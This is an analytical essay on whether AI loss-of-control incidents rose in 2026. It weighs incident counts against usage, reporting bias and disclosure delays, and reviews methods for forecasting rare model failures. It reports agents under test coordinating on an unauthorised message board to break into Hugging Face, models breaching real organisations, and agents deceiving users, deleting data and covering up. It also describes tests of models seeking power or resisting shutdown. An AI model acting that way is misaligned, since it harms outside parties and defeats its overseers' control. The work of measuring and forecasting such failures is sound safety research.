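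These later counts allow a rough version of the test that Diffenbaugh ran on the weather. If incidents had kept growing by 27% a month after the study ended, there would have been about 950 in July. At 47% a month, there would have been about 1,900. The Observatory found 306. This doesn't refute the study, which never presented its curve as a forecast, and the Observatory may have changed its searches since March. But a prediction of steady exponential growth based on the study would have failed within five months. The more modest claim that incidents have increased has held up better, since July's daily rate was still about five times that of the previous October.

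The jump from June to July is too large to be chance if the incidents were independent. It is also too fast for a change in the models alone to explain easily. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and software, disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the news may have led people to look harder at what their own agents were doing.

The Observatory also argues from the severity of incidents. According to Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the share of incidents in its more serious categories has been rising, particularly for deception and for acting against users' intentions. If people had only become more willing to post, one might expect many more trivial complaints and a falling share of serious ones. This is a reasonable point in favour of a real change, although readers are also most likely to share the striking cases and learn to recognise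 them.

### Break-ins by the laboratories' own agents

The Observatory leaves out tests and experiments, and the most serious failures of 2026 happened in tests. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The research organisation METR also examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, in a test of hacking ability. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of uncontrolled behaviour weeks earlier, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică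 a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, relaying Guardian reporting.

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models got into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. In August, AISI reported what it called a serious incident. According to Arab48, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had conducted a hacking campaign against real people during one of AISI's security tests.

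Știrile ProTV calls the Hugging Face campaign unprecedented. To check this, one can take the years through 2025 as the earlier period and define the class as agents under test breaking into an outsider's systems without being asked to. None of these accounts mentions a case from before 2026. People who think the rise is visible give this more weight than any regression. Three separate organisations had failures of a new kind within a few months, and two of them are leading developers with strong reasons to prevent such failures. Tommy Shaffer Shane told the Guardian that the Observatory sees similar behaviour in ordinary use, although people sometimes think it happens only in tests.

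#### One failure or 700?

Adding the Hugging Face attack to the Observatory's 306 incidents for July brings the total to 307 if one counts attacks, or about 1,006 if one counts agents. Incident databases also differ widely in what they count as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news articles. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) groups all of the Observatory's 300-odd July cases into a single entry, because they reached the monitor as one news story.

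The Hugging Face incident should count as one failure in estimates of how often such attacks happen. The agents ran in the same test and coordinated on the same message board, so the 700th agent's decision to join was hardly independent of the first 699. The number of agents should instead count as a measure of severity, like the number of machines they reached.

If the attack counts as one failure, the chance of it starting depends on how many such tests the laboratories ran, with how many agents, for how long and with what internet access. Only the laboratories know those numbers. The share of agents that failed, 700 of 1,200 or 58%, describes what happened once the attack was under way. If laboratories ran far more of these tests in 2026 than in 2025, a first break-in could have become likely without any change in the risk per test.

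### Posts are not uses

The same problem affects the 698 incidents from X. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × failure rate × chance that a failure gets recorded.

A 4.9-fold rise in the product can come from any of the three quantities. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare incidents with the volume of posts, which in effect corrects for the last one. If that correction is right, the remaining 2.9-fold rise comes from uses and the failure rate together. But if people used agents three times as much in late winter as in October, the failure rate per use would have changed by a factor of 2.9 ÷ 3, or just under 1, so it wouldn't have risen.

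If agent use tripled in 120 days, it grew by about 32% a month. That would be extraordinary for most products, but these months included the launches of OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two versions of OpenAI's Codex and several other systems built for agents. No public count covers agent use across all these products, so the tripling is an assumption. Anyone who treats the 2.9-fold rise as a rise in risk per use is also assuming something, namely that use stayed level.

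A fair objection is that this calculation corrects twice for the same thing. More users also write more posts, so the factor of 1.7 already includes some of the growth in use. In the extreme case, if the extra posts came only from extra users and people were no more or less ready to report failures, 4.9 should be divided by 3 alone, which leaves a 1.6-fold rise in the failure rate. So if use tripled, the risk could have stayed the same or risen by more than half, and we can't tell which from the X data.

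Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of this. They write that a true estimate of how readily models misbehave would require counting the interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't, which their method can't do. They also list more capable models, wider adoption, changed reporting and changed behaviour as possible reasons for the rise, and call for further work to separate them. They claim that the method can reveal trends and sudden spikes worth investigating. Readers have added the stronger claim that AI systems have become riskier per use.

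The lack of exposure data doesn't affect the simpler claim that failures have become more frequent, which is the one that matters to a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire. But a change in the share of failures that get recorded could undermine that claim.

### Who posts, and about what

The Observatory counts a failure only if somebody notices it, thinks it remarkable and posts it on X with a picture. Most of the cases in 2026 came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The researchers expect this method to miss far more cases than it catches. Many companies forbid staff to share transcripts, and less technical users may not recognise what they are seeing. Both are good reasons to think the true number is higher, but they don't show that it is rising, since a constant undercount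 has no effect on growth.

The undercount probably changed over time. A coding agent leaves a log of every command, which its user can screenshot, and often apologises in writing when confronted. Someone whose chatbot gave bad advice usually has weaker evidence. As users moved from chatbots to agents, the typical complaint would have become better documented, and better-documented incidents score higher. Because 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5, the threshold, slightly better evidence could have been enough for many posts to qualify. The paper acknowledges that the rise could reflect more reporting of high-quality evidence. Recalculating the trend with only the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more would be a useful check, and it would take little work because the scores already exist.

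Screenshots can also be faked, unlike links to shared chats. The scoring model is instructed to reject jokes, memes and promotional posts, which helps, but a careful forgery would pass. If stories of rogue agents attract more attention than they used to, people have more reason to invent them.

New products also complicate the comparison. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, came out in November 2025, so it could not have contributed to most of the first month. By February it accounted for some of the best-known cases. Those failures belong in any count of how many people AI agents harm, but they don't show that the agents people were already using in October became more dangerous. The researchers' search terms also include several names linked to OpenClaw, such as "clawdbot" and "moltbot", so the search may be better at finding incidents from early 2026 than from the previous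 autumn. Restricting the count to products that were available throughout the study period would deal with both problems.

Detection is one of the study's strengths, because the same model scored posts from every month with the same instructions. The rise therefore can't come from a scorer that grew more lenient. The study was less reliable at merging duplicates. It lists five posts about Replit, a coding tool, as five incidents, but two describe the deletion of the same database, two describe the same wiped codebase, and one is a round-up of several tools' mishaps. The database deletion appears to be the one that *Fortune* reported in July 2025, months before the study period began. A handful of such errors can't explain the rise from 65 to 319, but they show that the study dates incidents by when they were posted, which may be long after the failures happened.

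### Recent months look too quiet

Delay matters much more for failures that only a company can see. Anthropic's first break-in happened in April, but the public learned of it only on 30 July. Until then, anyone counting disclosed break-ins would have recorded none for April.

Delays in disclosure can distort a trend. Suppose the true number of failures is the same every month and half of them become public within 70 days, with a constant chance of disclosure per day. Someone who counts at the end of August will know of 89% of January's failures, 53% of June's and only 37% of July's. The flat series will look like a steep fall, and even a series that doubled between January and July would appear to have gone down. This delay strengthens the case for a rise, since the counts for the latest months in any record of company disclosures are likely to be too low.

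Entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on news reports, can appear long after the incidents they describe. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries added in May, June and July 2026. Among the first 122, 119 have an incident date, and only 41 of those dates fall within the three months. The earliest is from 2020. Twenty-six of the 41 are from May and nine are from June. This doesn't necessarily mean that May was nearly three times as bad as June, because editors had more time to find May's cases and had also searched for election videos from Kosovo, many of which appeared that month. Incident 1542, in which the agent deleted the woman's emails, happened on 23 February. It was added at least 67 days later, although users of X had posted about it 112 times within 17 days.

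An analyst can remove the false decline by counting, for each month, only the failures that became public within, say, 60 days of happening, and leaving out any month that ended less than 60 days ago. This discards some information, and it assumes that companies haven't become faster or slower at disclosing failures.

### News databases and driverless cars

If AI failures had grown fivefold, the older databases might show some sign of it. The AI Incident Database has grown, but by much less than that. It added 101 entries from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and, judging by its numbering, 108 in the next three months. It added 109 from February to April 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026) and 148 from May to July. Quarterly additions therefore rose 47% over three quarters, with most of the increase in the last one.

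Even this modest rise may come from how the database is edited. Atherton warns that clusters in the database partly reflect what the editors chose to research and should not be read as measures of how often harm occurred. Counts for past years also change because editors keep adding old cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

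The database isn't much use as a counterargument either, since it mostly covers other kinds of incidents. Only 11 of the 148 new entries fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Scams, fake videos and fabricated legal citations are far more common, and in many of those the AI did what its user wanted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database held only a small fraction of their 698 incidents, and argue that journalists tend not to report technical failures when there is no victim to interview.

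Whether AI incidents appear to be rising depends on the denominator. The OECD says on its incident monitor's page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. On X, credible incidents rose as a share of posts about misbehaving AI. Neither ratio accounts for how much people used AI. If newspapers published twice as many articles on AI company stocks, for example, the OECD's ratio would fall even if no system had become safer.

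Driverless cars are the one area of AI where companies routinely report the usage figures needed to turn incident counts into rates. California has long required companies that test autonomous cars on its roads to report the miles they drive, and Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, publishes its own mileage. Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) used this mileage to calculate crashes per million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. Recent robotaxi entries in the AI Incident Database include a Waymo car that entered a flooded road in San Antonio and another that got in the way of an ambulance in Austin. If a growing list of such incidents causes alarm, anyone can check the crash rate by dividing the number of crashes by the mileage.

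Even when crashes are counted per mile, researchers have to adjust the figures for human drivers before comparing them, because a mile of quiet suburb carries less risk than a mile of city centre and people fail to report many minor crashes. Agent-hours would have the same defects, but dividing by even a crude count of them, split by what the agent had permission to do, would be much better than dividing by posts.

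### What reporting laws collect

New laws will improve the record of serious failures but will mostly not record exposure. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The rules for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review. A serious incident means, broadly, death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Most of the Observatory's cases would not meet that definition.

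California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. California's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The definition may not cover an agent that breaks into a company's servers but injures nobody.

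When these laws come into force, the number of official reports will rise whether or not AI has become riskier. Analysts will have to treat each starting date as a break in the series. After that, the number of mandatory reports should be steadier than the number of posts on X, because legally required reporting depends less on whether someone chooses to post a screenshot.

None of the three laws requires a developer to state how many tasks or agent-hours produced the incidents it reports. Arab48 reports that Shaffer Shane has asked companies to disclose minor incidents and near-misses too, which would make the incident count much more complete. Companies could easily supply the usage figures, since they already measure use for billing. In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic divided incidents by usage for one of its own products, reporting cover-ups per million Claude Code transcripts.

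## The case for forecasting from a model's own failure probabilities

Incident records rarely include exposure, and they grow only after AI systems have failed. A developer that tests its own model avoids both problems because it knows exactly how many queries it sends and can send them before release. A test of 1,000 queries will almost never turn up a failure that happens once in 10 million, but supporters of forecasting argue that a model that behaved well in a test still had some probability of misbehaving, and that researchers can measure this probability even when it is too small to produce a failure in the test.

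A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same query, sent 1,000 times, can therefore produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, without the trick wording known as a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled its tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000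 would still mark about 63% of the requests. But the same judge marked only 18% for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so errors are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

### From one query to a tail of queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, base their forecast on the elicitation probability p, the chance that a single query produces the failure. Researchers can measure p by having the model answer the same query many times and counting the failures, but that takes millions of answers if p is one in a million. It is quicker to choose one harmful sentence in advance and multiply the probabilities the model gives to each successive token. If the sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 1%, p is 10^−20, which researchers can calculate by running the sentence through the model once.

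The shortcut underestimates the chance of a harmful answer because it measures the probability of only one sentence, and a model can reveal the same fact in thousands of different sentences. Jones and colleagues used it for most of their tests because it let them measure p for 100,000 queries at a time.

The next step is to rank the queries by p. In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the highest p is an estimate of the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is an estimate for one query in 100. The developer wants to know the level that one query in 100,000 reaches, or one in a billion.

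Suppose that the top 1% of queries start at p = 10^−6 and the top 0.1% at 10^−4. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 has multiplied p by 100. If it kept doing so with every tenfold step, p would be 1% for the one-in-10,000 query, 100% for the one-in-100,000 query and 10,000% for the one in a million, which is impossible. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each p into an elicitation score,

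ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, and it goes to infinity as p approaches 100%, so a forecast made in scores can never produce an impossible probability.

### Why the tail might be a straight line

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem concerns the highest of a large number of independent draws. If the distribution of that highest value settles into a stable shape as the number of draws grows, after suitable rescaling, the shape belongs to one of only three families. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores lead to the Gumbel family, for which the chance that the highest value exceeds x is

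1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β).

Here μ sets the location of the curve and β sets its width. Far out in the tail, ε is tiny, so 1 − e^(−ε) is very nearly ε. The logarithm of the chance is therefore very nearly −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x.

This describes the highest of n scores, and the forecast needs the scores of single queries. But when exceeding x is rare, the chance that the highest of n scores does it is about n times the chance that a single score does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication by n into the addition of a constant, so the line for single queries has the same slope. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high enough scores

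log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with training. Researchers have found that the logarithm of a language model's average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the error is itself the negative logarithm of a probability. Searching more queries for the highest p is also a kind of optimisation, so it may follow a similar law. This is a reason to try the line, but only data can show whether it holds.

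### The forecast, with an example

Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b,

and since log(1/n) = −log n,

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

The forecast probability is then e^(−e^(−Q(n))), which reverses the two logarithms in the score. Jones and colleagues print log n − b in the last formula, which doesn't follow from the step before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which reuses the method, has a plus sign instead of the minus.

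In the example, the two known points are:

| Query | p | Score ψ | log S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 10^−6 | −2.63 | −4.61 |
| One in 1,000 | 10^−4 | −2.22 | −6.91 |

The line through them has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For one query in 100,000, log n is 11.5, so Q is −1.41 and p is about 1.7%. With the minus sign, the formula would give 99.6%, so the sign is almost certainly a misprint.

When p is written as a power of ten, each tenfold step along the line multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Here the factor is two thirds, so the exponent goes from −6 to −4, then to −2.67 and −1.78, and 10^−1.78 is 1.7%.

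In their actual forecasts, Jones and colleagues use least squares to fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, rather than just two. With 1,000 queries, those scores cover roughly the range from one query in 100 to one in 1,000, so the slope is estimated over a single factor of ten, however far the line is then extended. In the two-point example, the forecast would have dropped from 1.7% to 0.3% if the highest p had been about three times lower, and risen to 6.4% if it had been about three times higher. Fitting ten scores makes the forecast less sensitive to such changes, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on which queries happen to be in the evaluation.

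The researchers can use the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest p among n queries, which was 1.7% in the example above. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen level. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million would produce the failure at least 10% of the time. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure across all n queries.

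The aggregate risk, which is the average p across queries, gives the expected failure rate. If the line in the example held for every query, this average would be about 1.3 in a million, or one failure per 750,000 queries. More than 90% of it would come from queries rarer than one in 1,000. An evaluation of 1,000 queries would contain hardly any of these, so the developer would have to estimate nearly all of the risk by extrapolation.

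### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues ran their main test on two Anthropic models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and on their base models. A model failed if it gave away information about one of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. The researchers split these at random into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then fitted the line to an evaluation set and compared the forecast with the highest p in the deployment set.

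"Deployment" here means a held-out part of the same machine-written queries. No customer sent them, and no time passed between the evaluation and the deployment. The test shows whether the tail continues in a straight line when nothing changes except the number of queries.

For comparison, the researchers fitted a normal curve to all the scores in the evaluation set and used it to estimate the extreme scores. They call this the log-normal method because it treats −log p as log-normally distributed. It relies mostly on ordinary queries to estimate the scores of the worst ones, while the line uses only the ten worst queries.

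| Misuse forecasts | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, average error (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were that close. The line also erred more often on the high side, which is safer when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

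However, some forecasts missed by a lot. Although 72% were off by at most one order of magnitude, the average error over all of them was 1.7 orders, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders on average. These errors matter less because many of the true values were tiny, some below 10^−20, and a developer has little reason to care whether a risk is 10^−20 or 10^−24. Measured as a probability, the average error was below two percentage points, but that is easy to achieve when most of the true values are close to zero.

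Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the line's average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, but the log-normal method's by less than 0.1. One would expect this difference if the highest scores contain information about the tail that the ordinary scores lack.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the fixed sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times, and the researchers counted answers that contained a key word for the substance. In some cases, a deployment query produced the key word more than half the time although no evaluation query had. The forecast exceeded one half in 75% of those cases, while a developer looking only at the worst evaluation query would have missed them all.

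Another test is closer to the failures of 2026 because the models made bad choices without anyone pushing them to. The researchers wrote questions with two possible answers, one of which had the model seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They then varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, in 100,000 ways, for example by making it a medical or sales assistant. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When no system prompt in the evaluation had raised that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, both errors were larger and the gap between them was smaller, at 0.14 compared with 0.18. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

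In all these tests, the larger set was at most 900 times the size of the smaller one, except in some aggregate-risk tests that reused queries to simulate up to 500,000. For a product with a billion queries a day, developers would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million from an evaluation of 1,000. Jones and colleagues think their line could extend that far, but they haven't shown it, and they didn't study what happens when people change the kind of query they send. Schwarzer and Niekum find that the forecasts can be far too low when the evaluation lacks a rare kind of query. OpenAI has since checked forecasts of another type against real use.

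### Making rare failures common

An alternative to extending a line is to sample in a way that makes failures common and then correct for the change, which statisticians call importance sampling. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer once in a million tries, and a tampered version of it gives that answer once in ten. The tester collects 1,000 answers from the tampered version and gets about 100 harmful ones. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, because the tampered version makes it 100,000 times more likely. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 10^−5 / 1,000, or one in a million, and it takes 1,000 answers instead of several million.

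If p(y) is the probability of an answer y in the real model and q(y) is its probability in the tampered one, each harmful answer gets the weight p(y)/q(y), and the estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of answers. The estimate is right on average as long as q(y) is above zero for every harmful answer the real model can give. But individual estimates can still be badly wrong. If the real model fails in two equally likely ways and the tampered one almost never fails in the second way, nearly every test will produce an estimate of half the true risk. Very occasionally, a test will include a failure of the second kind, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high.

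Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem for language models and named it low probability estimation. They used very small models and a very simple event, which was that the model's top prediction after a prompt of randomly chosen tokens is one specified token. They ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each method estimated these probabilities with 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of the events to occur even once under plain sampling.

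Their importance sampling changed the prompts to favour tokens that pushed the model towards the target. They compared it with a method that can give an estimate even if the target never occurs in any run. This method splits the model's internal state just before its output into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. The 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

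Importance sampling gave the better estimates in these tests, but it requires the tester to find the failure first, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in alternatives. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is easy to say how likely a chosen code is, even though nobody can find an input that produces it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets, a search over prompts often finds nothing and the estimate falls to zero. It also finds that assuming independence tends to produce overestimates for rare events.

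Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers. They make a less safe version of a model by adjusting its internal state in a direction associated with harmful answers, then reweight its answers to correct for the change. Their estimates match those from plain sampling but require 10 to 20 times fewer answers, so 500 are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method doesn't require Jones and colleagues' fixed sentence, and its results can be used in the same kind of forecast for unseen queries. The tester needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so outsiders can't do this with most commercial models.

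A tester could also blend the original model's next-token probabilities with those of a less safe version, measure the failure rate in blends where failures are common, and extend the trend to the original. This would reduce the number of answers needed only if the trend stayed regular all the way to the original and the two versions failed in the same ways.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the tampered version instead. They adjust the model's weights in steps to make the event more common, and limit the adjustment when a few answers begin to dominate the estimate. For events in which particular tokens appear, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, they report that the method reduces computation by an average factor of more than 800, including the training. They checked their estimates against independently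 known probabilities, which is rare in this field. However, the models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the training requires a measure of how close an answer is to the event.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from statistical physics for studying events that ordinary simulations almost never produce. The researchers start with a text, cut it at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and then keep or reject the result by a rule that favours extreme texts. They repeat this many times, varying the strength of this preference, then combine the samples and correct for it. Their model writes children's stories, and the "failure" was a story that is very hard to read. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generated texts were enough to reach ones that should occur once in a hundred trillion.

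Nobody can confirm a figure like that by plain sampling. The method also depends on a score that changes gradually, as readability does. Whether an agent deleted a database is a yes-or-no outcome, and a near-miss may look like normal work until the last command. Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities and got no hits for those rarer than about one in 100,000.

Extrapolation has a practical advantage despite its errors, because Jones and colleagues' line requires only probabilities and no actual failures. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. A tester who makes a chatbot write thousands of harmful answers can delete them, but one who makes a hacking agent more reckless in order to count its break-ins needs to be sure that the agent can't reach the internet. The laboratories' tests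 in 2026 showed that this containment can fail.

### From two forecasts to a risk ratio

An AI developer can run last year's model and this year's model on the same queries and forecast each model's probability of a rare failure. The forecast for the new model is p₁, the forecast for the old one is p₀, and the change under study is the difference between the models. The old model's forecast is the closest AI equivalent to a climate simulation without human influence, and it takes far less computation than running the old model until enough rare failures appear.

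Take the model from the example as the old one. Suppose that for the new model the top 1% of queries start at p = 10^−8 and the top 0.1% at 10^−5:

| Query | Old model | New model | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 10^−6 | 10^−8 | 0.01 |
| One in 1,000 | 10^−4 | 10^−5 | 0.1 |
| One in 100,000 | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.67 |
| One in 10 million | 16% | 17% | 1.06 |

The new model seems 100 times safer on the one-in-100 query and slightly more dangerous on the one-in-10-million query. Averaged over all queries, it would fail 0.48 times as often as the old one. A developer that compared the models only on common queries would greatly overestimate the improvement.

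Rankings of real models can change in a similar way. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the models answered each request only a few times. With about 1,000 answers per request, the order reversed.

A ratio of two uncertain forecasts may be less reliable than either. If both models are tested on the same queries, though, some of the errors should cancel, much as climate models agree better on relative changes than on absolute probabilities. Nobody appears to have tested this for successive AI models. The nearest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who used their forecasts to predict which of two attack-writing models, one cheap and one expensive, would find the more effective attack for the same money. The forecasts were right in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always naming the more frequent winner. When the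 two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right in 79% of cases. Such a comparison can therefore reveal a big change in risk, but a claim that risk has doubled would need much better evidence.

The ratio also holds use fixed, so it leaves out growth in use, which can outweigh a lower failure rate per query.

The comparison also doesn't allow for changes in what people ask, which can have a very large effect. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For Microsoft's model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when the request asked for ways to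 "belittle" someone instead. If users of the new model phrase things a little differently, or give it harder jobs because it is more capable, the ratio from last year's queries may not apply. The developer could repeat the comparison on this year's queries, but it will have those only after release.

The published tests are also limited to single answers, multiple-choice questions and short texts, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days and communicated with each other. The probability of a whole break-in depends on every command, on what the other computers send back and on what the other agents do, so a developer would have to simulate all of these many times to estimate that probability.

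Finally, a developer can forecast only the failures that it has thought to define. Each method needs a fixed sentence, a key word or an automated judge to determine whether an output counts as a failure. This works for known dangers such as weapon recipes, but it is much harder for a failure that differs in kind from everything on record. To forecast the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have needed to ask beforehand how likely its agents were to set up an unauthorised message board and attack another company together.

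## The case that too few failures are on record to tell

Nobody can forecast a failure they haven't thought to define, so evidence about new kinds of failure has to come from counting them after they happen. Sceptics say these counts are too small to support a conclusion, because the present record would look much the same whether or not the risk had changed. Simple statistics can show when that is true. The sceptics don't claim that AI systems have become safer, or even that the risk has stayed the same.

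### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent completes n tasks without a failure. If its failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3. This is the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with a complication rate of zero. They recommend it for samples of more than 30.

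After 1 million tasks without a failure, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, which is 30 times the rate of one in 10 million in the earlier example. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million would take 30 million tasks without a failure.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells a medical example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). A dye that radiologists had used for years caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye had caused none in its first 167. The upper bound on the new dye's rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old dye's rate, so the new dye could have been harmless or much worse than the old one. Even if it was exactly as dangerous, there was a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

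The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a drug trial's investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a developer's monitoring catches only a third of an agent's failures, the upper bound after n tasks with no detected failures is 9/n.

Comparing two such bounds can be misleading. If an old model has no failures in 1 million tasks and a new one has none in 20 million, their upper bounds are 3 and 0.15 failures per million tasks. The new model seems 20 times safer only because people used it more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision-makers who use the rule of three to compare options may make incoherent assessments.

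### None before and five after

Suppose an analyst has no failures on record for one period and five for the next. If the failure rate per task didn't change and both periods had the same number of tasks, each failure was equally likely to fall in either period. The chance that all five fall in the later one is (1/2)^5, or 0.031, which is below the usual 5% threshold. But if the later period had four times as many tasks, it had four fifths of the total, and the chance is (4/5)^5, or 0.33.

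| Chance of a record at least this lopsided if the rate per task is unchanged | Equal exposure | 4 times the exposure | 20 times the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before, 5 after | 0.031 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 1 before, 5 after | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| None before, 14 after | below 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.51 |

With twentyfold growth, it would take 62 failures after a period with none to pass the test. The second row shows that even when exposure is equal, a single earlier failure that nobody reported, or that a company disclosed late, is enough to undo the result.

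The analyst can't calculate a risk ratio from the first row, because that would mean dividing by zero. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists several ways around this, including a continuity correction, which adds a small number to each count. Adding the customary 0.5 gives 5.5 / 0.5, or a ratio of 11, but adding 0.1 gives 51, so the answer depends mostly on the correction. Reporting a range is more honest. If exposure stayed equal, the 95% lower bound on the ratio is 1.2 and there is no upper bound. If exposure grew fourfold, the lower bound is 0.3, so the risk per task might have fallen by 70%.

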